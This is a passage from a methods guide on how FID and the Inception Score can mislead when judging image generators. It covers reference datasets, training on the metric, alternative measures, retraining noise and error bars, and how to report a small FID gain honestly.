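### How the reference dataset changes the result

The same improvement can lower FID on one dataset and raise it on another. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) tested the same range of sampling steps with captions and reference images from six datasets. They measured how much of the variation in FID is associated with precision (realism) and how much with recall (variety). The two shares can add up to more than 100 percent because precision and recall change together.

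| Reference dataset | FID as ImageReward improves | Variation in FID explained by precision | By recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces) | Falls | 99% | 67% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | Falls | 95% | 0% |
| MJHQ-30K (Midjourney images) | In between | 73% | 3% |
| ImageNet | Rises | 69% | 95% |
| Flickr30K (everyday scenes) | Rises | 31% | 85% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | Rises | 68% | 83% |

Lee and Pak attribute the difference to how images are spread in feature space, where photographs of faces lie close together and everyday scenes lie farther apart. Their measure of density, based on the distance from each image to its 80th nearest neighbour, explains 55 percent of the differences between datasets in how FID responds to ImageReward. That figure comes from only six datasets, so it is suggestive at best. Density also can't be the whole explanation, because FID behaves worse on COCO and ImageNet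 than on MJHQ-30K, even though both are slightly denser by this measure.

Lee and Kim offer a more direct explanation. In all six comparisons, extra steps shift the average generated image in a similar direction, closer to the face photographs and further from COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet. Both studies used only Stable Diffusion 1.5, so other generators may behave differently, and neither study had human raters.

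So in the invented table, a better FID on dataset X and a worse FID on dataset Y may not reflect any difference in image quality. A training loss that makes compositions simpler could cause both.

### Training a generator on FID

For years FID was hard to use as a training loss, because it needs tens of thousands of images while a training step typically handles at most about a thousand. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* describes a method that keeps a running average of the feature statistics over many recent steps and adjusts the generator only through the current 1,024 images. Yang and colleagues, who developed the method, applied it to pMF-B, a one-step ImageNet image generator.

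They then measured the Fréchet distance in six feature spaces and divided each distance by that of real validation photographs, which the generator had not trained on. A ratio of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training photographs as other real photographs are. The table compares the original network with one trained further on Inception features and one trained further on features from SigLIP, another network that links images and text:

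| Feature space | Original | Trained on Inception | Trained on SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.98 | 0.48 | 4.60 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.93 | 1.26 | 2.69 |
| DINOv2 | 10.13 | 7.52 | 4.27 |
| MAE | 13.81 | 8.51 | 9.09 |
| SigLIP | 31.03 | 26.02 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 23.30 | 21.07 | 10.84 |
| Average ratio | 13.70 | 10.81 | 5.85 |
| FID | 3.31 | 0.81 | 7.71 |

Training a network on Inception features lowered its FID to 0.81, less than half that of real validation photographs (1.68). In the other five feature spaces, its images are further from the training data than real photographs are, up to 26 times as far. The network trained on SigLIP features has by far the highest FID of the three networks, but Yang and colleagues found that its images had better object structure than those from the network with the lowest FID.

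Training JiT, a generator that normally works in many steps, on Inception features alone made the average ratio worse. For the smallest version, the ratio rose from 15.65 to 22.48 while FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76. The training also turned JiT into a one-step generator, cutting network evaluations per image from 200 to one, and that change may explain some of the rise in the ratio.

*AdvFD* shows that FID can improve while images become visibly noisier. Gao and colleagues froze pMF-B and learned a single perturbation for its images, solely to lower FID. The perturbation added visible, fine-grained noise, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, a 23 percent drop. They also tracked JiT-B as it trained on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4 percent while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5 percent.

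Gao and colleagues' remedy adds another feature network that keeps learning throughout training to find differences between real and generated images. For JiT-B, this lowered the average ratio over three feature spaces not used as training targets from 8.45 to 6.03. It takes extra computing time, but spending the same time on the original method made FID worse, from 1.00 to 1.71. The remedy is useful to a team that trains on Fréchet distances, but it doesn't help a reader judge someone else's FID. Gao and colleagues did not test it with human raters.

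### Inflating the Inception Score

The Inception Score is easier to inflate than FID because it is computed without real images. Barratt and Sharma reached 900 by adjusting pixels, as described earlier, but a generator can also score higher than real photographs without this. In the earlier two-class example, real photographs score 1.44 if the classifier is 90 percent sure of each one. A generator that makes only the most typical cats and dogs can score up to 2 with less variety than the photographs.

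Generators can have a higher Inception Score than real photographs. ImageNet's validation photographs score 232, the original pMF-B network scores 255, and the version trained on SigLIP features scores 399. A rise beyond the score of real photographs means that the classifier is more certain of each picture or that the classes are more evenly spread, neither of which makes the pictures more realistic.

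Yang and colleagues also trained pMF-B to improve Inception-based scores as far as they could, using a learning rate 100 times their usual one. The Inception Score reached 660 and FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but the images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours. The average ratio over the six feature spaces rose to 50.66. When a paper reports gains in both FID and the Inception Score, each gain therefore only weakly confirms the other, since both scores depend on the same classifier.

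### Where the scores do follow visible quality

FID is still useful despite these failures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues themselves consider it highly dependable for following the progress of a training run, and say that large values reliably indicate failed training. They also report that a lower FID from changes such as a better learning rate usually means better images. Their evidence for this is informal, from conversations with people who have trained more than 10,000 generative models between them. They think the danger lies in comparing two quite different architectures or training set-ups. Barratt and Sharma mention earlier evidence that the Inception Score agrees well with human ratings of realism on CIFAR-10.

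Direct optimisation can also improve images. When pMF-B was trained on Inception features, its distance fell in all six feature spaces, and Yang and colleagues judged its images better than before. In their study, 17 people cast 2,929 votes between pairs of three-by-three image grids. The voters preferred the further-trained network to the original for all three generator families.

However, the networks in that study were trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE features together. The votes show that training on Fréchet distances can produce better images, but not that a lower FID guarantees them. Voters still preferred real photographs to the best generator's images, even though the generator's FID of 0.77 was lower than the photographs'.

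### Alternative measures and their costs

Each alternative removes some of these problems:

| Measure | What it improves | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features | Depends less on ImageNet classes | Still mixes quality and variety | One more pass over the images; few older scores to compare with |
| CMMD | Replaces the features and drops the Gaussian assumption | Depends on what CLIP has learned | The same |
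| Average over six feature spaces | Harder to satisfy by exploiting one network | Depends on which networks are chosen and how they are weighted | Six passes, and every baseline needs new scores |
| Human raters | Measure visible quality directly | Can't easily notice missing variety | Hundreds to thousands of votes per comparison |

CMMD combines CLIP features with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that compares similarities between images:

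$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here *x* and *x′* are the features of two real images, and *y* and *y′* those of two generated ones. The function *k* is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two collections follow the same distribution, images are as similar across the collections as within them, and the distance is zero. CMMD can be estimated without bias, so it avoids FID's dependence on the number of images. *M3-Score* (2026) summarises evidence that FID can contradict human raters, miss gradual improvements and even improve when images are distorted, while CMMD behaved consistently in the same tests. It also points out that CLIP learned from natural images, so it may be unreliable for assessing medical scans.

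Most of CMMD's resistance to the ImageNet shortcut probably comes from its CLIP features rather than its new distance. KID, an older measure, uses a similar distance with Inception features, and the image selection of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues made KID as misleading as FID.

Lee and Pak found that the reference dataset still affects scores computed with DINOv2 features. These scores also change when a model is retrained, so a team still needs to train several networks for each method it compares.

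The average over six feature spaces can also hide large changes in some of them. For the original pMF-B network, SigLIP and CLIP make up two thirds of the total, so a large change in Inception or ConvNeXt features hardly changes the average. Reporting the six ratios separately avoids this. Yang and colleagues say their average should not replace human evaluation.

Detecting a small difference with human raters takes many votes. If people truly prefer the new images 55 percent of the time, a study needs about 780 independent votes to detect this with 80 percent power. At 51 percent, it needs about 19,600. Votes from the same person are not fully independent, so a real study needs more. The images should also come from several networks per arm.

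### Which failures could produce a gain of 2 percent

All of these effects are large enough to explain a small drop in FID. Matching only the top ImageNet class lowered FID on faces by 13 percent, and the learned noise lowered it by 23 percent. The effects are not equally likely in cell 1, where the two models differ only in the loss function.

When FID falls but the images are no better, the most likely cause is a change in the mix of images, because almost any new loss could shift it slightly. In Lee and Kim's COCO experiment, the gap between the average real and the average generated image along the simplicity direction accounts for about 20 percent of FID. FID squares this gap, so closing it by one twentieth would lower FID by about 2 percent, even if every image stayed as sharp and realistic as before. Precision and recall, or a second reference dataset, might reveal such a shift, but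 DINOv2 features alone might not, because Lee and Kim found the same kind of direction in them.

A model can lower its FID without producing better images by matching the ImageNet features that FID measures. This is a serious possibility if the new loss uses a network trained on ImageNet, for example to compare generated and real images, and it is also possible if the team filtered its training data with such a network. In both cases, a Fréchet distance with CLIP or DINOv2 features is a good check. If FID falls by 2 percent and the other distances don't move, the gain probably has little to do with visible quality.

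A generator is unlikely to learn noise like that in *AdvFD* unless its loss contains Inception features or FID itself. Choosing settings and checkpoints by their FID can also lower the score without improving the images, but this effect is far weaker than that of training on the score.

People may not be able to see a 2 percent gain even when it is real. In the study by Stein and colleagues, participants were wrong equally often about two generators whose Fréchet distances differed by 6 percent. If the team in cell 1 wants to claim that images at 14.7 look better than images at 15.0, it has to ask people to judge the images.

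## What to report so that others can judge a small gain

Many of the checks so far depend on facts that only the team knows, such as how many settings it tried and which runs it left out. The team can easily record these facts if it starts before training, but nobody can reliably reconstruct them a year later.

### A procedure from planning to publication

Before training, the team writes down:

- the main measure, including the number of images and the program that computes it
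- the cells, and the comparison that will carry the claim, such as the average over all six
- the number of tuning trials per arm, and the rule for choosing settings and checkpoints
- the number of training seeds, the statistical test, and what counts as a failed run

A dated commit in a public code repository is enough to show that the plan came first. The team can still change the plan, for example if architecture C fails to train, as long as the paper mentions the change. Readers can then tell a planned comparison from one the team picked after seeing the results.

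During training, the team logs every run it starts, with the code version, settings, training seed and outcome. The log includes failed runs because they can change an average by more than the claimed gain. In the learning-rate experiments of Dufour and colleagues, one SiT-B run at the highest rate ended with a guided FID of 31.3, while the others clustered around 17. If the other nine had all scored 17, the bad run would raise the average from 17 to 18.4, an increase of 8 percent. Dufour and colleagues warn that a score at this rate is misleading without the number of runs that diverged.

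One script scores both arms and saves the settings beside each score: the reference file, the sampling method, the number of network evaluations, the guidance scale and the sampling seeds. The team also needs a fixed rule for combining the scores from several image sets into one. Dufour and colleagues ranked their 25 main networks by the average of ten scores and then by the lowest of the ten, and a different network came first each time.

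In the paper, the team prints the score of every final run, at least in an appendix. With five runs per arm in cell 1, that is only ten numbers, and readers can use them to calculate any ± or test they prefer. A language-technology conference already asks for most of the other details. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) includes the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the range searched for each hyperparameter, and the criterion for choosing among the settings. A caption for cell 1 could cover all this in a few lines:

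> FID is the mean over five networks per arm (training seeds 1 to 5), each scored on one set of 50,000 images generated without guidance. ± is the standard deviation across the five networks. Each arm had ten tuning trials. We started 31 runs; one baseline run diverged, and we repeated it with a new seed.

### Files that let an outsider recheck the result

| Published file | What an outsider can check | What remains unknown |
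|---|---|---|
| Code and configuration files | Whether the arms differ only in the loss; what happens after retraining | Whether the printed scores came from this code |
| Trained networks | The resampling spread, other guidance scales and other measures | The retraining spread, unless there is a network for each seed |
| Generated images | Resizing, other feature networks and human preferences | What other sampling seeds would give |
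| Inception features of the images | The FID calculation and bootstrap error bars | Whether the team resized and saved the images correctly |
| Reference statistics | Whether both arms used the same file | How the team prepared the real images |
| Score of every run | Every average, ± and test in the paper | Whether the team left out any runs |
| Log of all runs | Tuning budgets, failures and selection | Whether the log is complete |

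A set of 50,000 images at 256 × 256 pixels takes up about 10 gigabytes uncompressed, and its Inception features take up about 0.4 gigabytes. The scores of all runs fit into a small text file, so there is no practical reason to withhold them.

Few teams publish everything. Hemmat et al. say they release their code, the cached features of the real and generated images, and the bootstrap script with its random seeds, but not the trained generators, because they could be misused. An outsider can therefore reproduce their error bars exactly but can't generate new images from their networks. She et al. also publish code without trained networks, but retraining is a realistic check, at least on MNIST, where their best model takes 44 minutes to train on one GPU.

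### What NeurIPS asks about error bars

NeurIPS (2026) requires a checklist with every submission and rejects papers that lack one without reviewing them. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable, and add a justification of one or two sentences. Reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes them with the paper.

The seventh question is whether the paper reports suitable and correctly defined error bars, or other information about statistical significance. Authors who answer yes should state which source of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them and under what assumptions, and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors. They need error bars only for the experiments that support their main claims. Under the eighth question, on computing resources, authors should disclose whether the whole project took more computation than the reported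 experiments, for instance because of failed or preliminary runs. An honest answer gives readers a rough idea of how much selection took place.

The blog post *standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) describes how NeurIPS expanded its question about error bars in 2023 and again in 2024, when it added the instruction to state the factors of variability. Recht thinks it reasonable to ask whether a result is stable, but calls the expansion "statistics creep". For FID, the 2024 addition is the most useful part of the question, because the variation behind a ± can come from several sources.

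Authors who answer yes to the question must name the source of variation, but it doesn't have to be the one that matters for their claim. They can report error bars from a single trained network and still claim that their training method is better.

### How authors answer

Three papers from 2026 show how little the yes or no reveals.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, answered no, explaining that an error bar is "too expensive and is highly uncommon for our community". They studied autoencoders, which compress images before a diffusion or flow model works on them, and proposed a score to predict the FID of the finished generator. They tested the score by training 25 SiT networks on top of 13 public autoencoders.

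The second half of their justification describes the field accurately, but single runs aren't more reliable because they are common. The first half is only partly right. Repeating all 25 training runs would take a lot of compute, but their main claim is about a correlation, and an error bar for a correlation needs no further training. For the larger SiT networks without guidance, the correlation across the 13 autoencoders was 0.89, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.67 to 0.97 by the standard formula. Xu and colleagues also mark which correlations are statistically significant, and NeurIPS accepts significance tests as grounds for answering yes.

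She and her colleagues also answered no, but explained that they had used one sampling seed, 99, throughout and single training runs on every dataset except MNIST. They said that further repetition on the larger datasets would require a lot of computation, since each additional sampling seed takes about 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

Hemmat and colleagues answered yes because they reported bootstrap error bars, and said that limited computing resources kept them from retraining. Although She and colleagues answered no, they provide more evidence about retraining, because they trained a second MNIST network from scratch.

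NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of papers on evaluations and datasets that a "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection and that they should reward authors for being open about limitations. The NeurIPS instructions to authors give the computation needed for error bars as an example of a proper justification for a "no". The checklist is therefore a way to disclose what a paper did, and readers still have to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

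### How expensive repeated training is

The computing time needed to measure noise is a serious objection. Dufour and colleagues used about 100,000 hours on H100 GPUs, which would take a single GPU more than 11 years, and few groups have access to that much.

A team testing one claim needs far less training than that study, which covered four model sizes, ten learning rates and several sources of randomness. Its main experiment, with 25 networks of the second-smallest size, took about 3 percent of all the training steps.

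How practical it is to retrain depends mostly on the model. On a shrunken version of ImageNet, the model of She and colleagues trains in about 29 hours on one GPU. Ten runs per arm would take 580 GPU-hours if the baseline takes as long to train, or a little over three days on eight GPUs. The ImageNet network of Karras and colleagues took roughly 10,000 GPU-hours to train. Seven runs per arm, the number needed to detect a 2 percent gain at a CoV of 1.3 percent, would take 140,000 GPU-hours, which would be unreasonable to demand from a university group.

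Between these extremes, whether a team can repeat its runs depends partly on its priorities. Hemmat and colleagues spent at least 1.7 million training steps on ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one part of a method at a time. Two more runs each of ORCA and its strongest rival, at 200,000 steps per run, would have taken 0.8 million steps, or two to four days on their four GPUs. Ablations test why the method works, which repeated runs do not, and reviewers often ask for them. But a team with enough compute for many ablations can usually repeat its main comparison a few times.

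Large gaps don't need repeated training runs. With 11 network evaluations per image, She and colleagues report an FID of 12.55 on downsampled ImageNet, against 20.29 for the earlier method. That 38 percent gap is far larger than any published spread in FID between retrained ImageNet models. Only their 3 percent gap at 51 evaluations would need more runs.

### Cheaper designs

For the invented table, a team could consider these designs. The figures assume a CoV of 1.3 percent and 80 percent power:

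| Design | Networks | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs per arm with a small model, one per arm with a large one | 20 small, 2 large | A gain of about 1.6% for the small model | That the gain carries over to the large model |
| Seven runs per arm in cell 1, one in each other cell | 24 | A gain of about 2.0% in cell 1 | A gain in any other cell |
| Two runs per arm in all six cells | 24 | An average gain of about 1.5% | A gain in any particular cell |
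| One run per arm and a published noise estimate | 12 | That a gap is too small to be convincing | That the team's own recipes are equally stable |
| One run per arm and a weaker claim | 12 | Which of the trained networks scored lower | Which loss is better |

Small experiments save money only if they are not much noisier than large ones. Twenty runs of She and colleagues' best MNIST model would take about 15 hours, half as long as one run on the shrunken ImageNet. But their smaller MNIST models had a CoV of 5 to 8 percent, and at 5 percent, ten runs per arm can reliably detect only gains above about 6 percent. A smaller version of the same architecture on the same dataset is a better choice, since the CoV of SiT stayed between 0.7 and 2.1 percent at every size. The single pair of large networks adds little evidence, because the comparison would favour the loss half the time even if the loss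 had no effect at that size.

NeurIPS asks for error bars on the experiments behind the main claim, and retraining one decisive cell fits that request. The team has to choose the cell before it sees any results. If it picks cell 3 because of the 3.4 percent gain there, it should count only the new runs. The team could instead spread the same 24 networks across all the cells, with two per arm. That is better for a claim about the loss in general, while retraining one cell is better for a claim about architecture A on dataset X.

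Borrowing a noise estimate requires no extra training runs, but the estimate may come from the wrong kind of model. If the noise is 1.3 percent, as for SiT, two single runs must differ by 3.6 percent to stand out from it. If it is 3.8 percent, the GAN median, they must differ by 10.5 percent. A borrowed estimate is therefore more useful for ruling out a weak claim than for supporting a strong one.

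A team can get some repeats with little extra work. Most ablations include the unchanged method for comparison, and the team can retrain it with a new seed each time instead of copying the earlier score. The gap between the two ORCA runs became public because one ablation included a fresh run. After five such ablations with the same training length, a team would have five scores for its own method but would still need repeats of the baseline.

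### Shared benchmarks and replication

Shared software makes it easier to run a fair baseline. *StudioGAN* (2022) presents a PyTorch library with 30 GANs, built from components that include seven architectures, four adversarial losses and 13 regularisation methods. A team can swap one loss for another without changing the rest of the code, and score both versions with the same program. MMGeneration and Mimicry are similar collections, with 16 and 6 GANs respectively.

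StudioGAN compared its Inception Scores and FIDs with those in the original papers on four datasets. It reproduced most of the GANs, but not PD-GAN, ACGAN, LOGAN, SAGAN or BigGAN-Deep. The successes show that those recipes work when other people use them. The failures are harder to interpret, since the original paper may have omitted a detail, computed the score differently or reported a lucky run. Training each recipe several more times would help to identify lucky runs, because an original score far outside the range of the new scores is unlikely to be typical.

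A reproduced score is also weak evidence for a gain of 2 percent unless the replication is at least that precise. If a replication's FID is within 5 percent of the published value, the training recipe is probably sound, but the original gain over the baseline could have disappeared. A replication of a small gain has to retrain both the proposed model and the baseline and report the difference between their scores.

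### The invented table, reported again

With one run per arm, the team should have published something like this:

| Cell | Architecture | Dataset | Fall in FID | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | X | 2.0% | −1.6% to 5.6% |
| 2 | A | Y | 1.1% | −2.5% to 4.7% |
| 3 | B | X | 3.4% | −0.2% to 7.0% |
| 4 | B | Y | −0.4% | −4.0% to 3.2% |
| 5 | C | X | 0.8% | −2.8% to 4.4% |
| 6 | C | Y | 2.6% | −1.0% to 6.2% |
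| Average | | | 1.6% | 0.1% to 3.1% |

> We trained one network per arm in each cell and scored it on five sets of 50,000 images. The intervals assume a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 1.3 percent, which others measured on SiT networks; we did not measure our own. In cell 1, the FIDs were 15.0 and 14.7, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across image sets from one network. We ran ten tuning trials per arm in cell 1 and used the chosen settings in all cells with new training seeds. The table includes every final run.

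The ±0.06 is still there, but the caption explains what it covers, and the intervals now reflect retraining.

To see how more runs would change the claim, suppose that the six average gains stayed exactly the same and that the team measured a CoV of 1.3 percent in every cell:

| Runs per arm | Networks | Interval for cell 1 | Interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (borrowed CoV) | 12 | −1.6% to 5.6% | 0.1% to 3.1% |
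| 3 | 36 | −0.9% to 4.9% | 0.7% to 2.5% |
| 10 | 120 | 0.8% to 3.2% | 1.1% to 2.1% |

The intervals for the average use noise estimates pooled from all six cells. The abstract should say "lower FID" in each case, because nobody has asked people to compare the images. It should also limit the claim to these cells, because two datasets can't represent all others.

With one run per arm, the evidence allows this wording:

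> The new loss gave a lower FID in five of six cells, by 1.6 percent on average, with one training run per arm. Retraining alone could produce any one of these differences, and the average is only suggestive because we took the noise estimate from elsewhere.

With three runs per arm, the team can make a claim about the average but not about individual cells. Cell 3 exceeds the ordinary threshold of 2.9 percent, but it fails once the team corrects for six comparisons:

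> Across these six cells, the new loss lowered FID by 1.6 percent on average (95 percent interval 0.7 to 2.5, three runs per arm). We cannot say which cells benefit.

With ten runs per arm, the gains in cells 1, 3 and 6 are significant even after that correction. The gains would also differ from one another by more than noise can explain, since a spread this wide would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tables if the true gain were equal everywhere. The average then hides the most useful result, and the abstract should report the cells separately:

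> The new loss lowered FID by 2.0 to 3.4 percent in three of six combinations of architecture and dataset (ten runs per arm). We found no clear effect in the other three.
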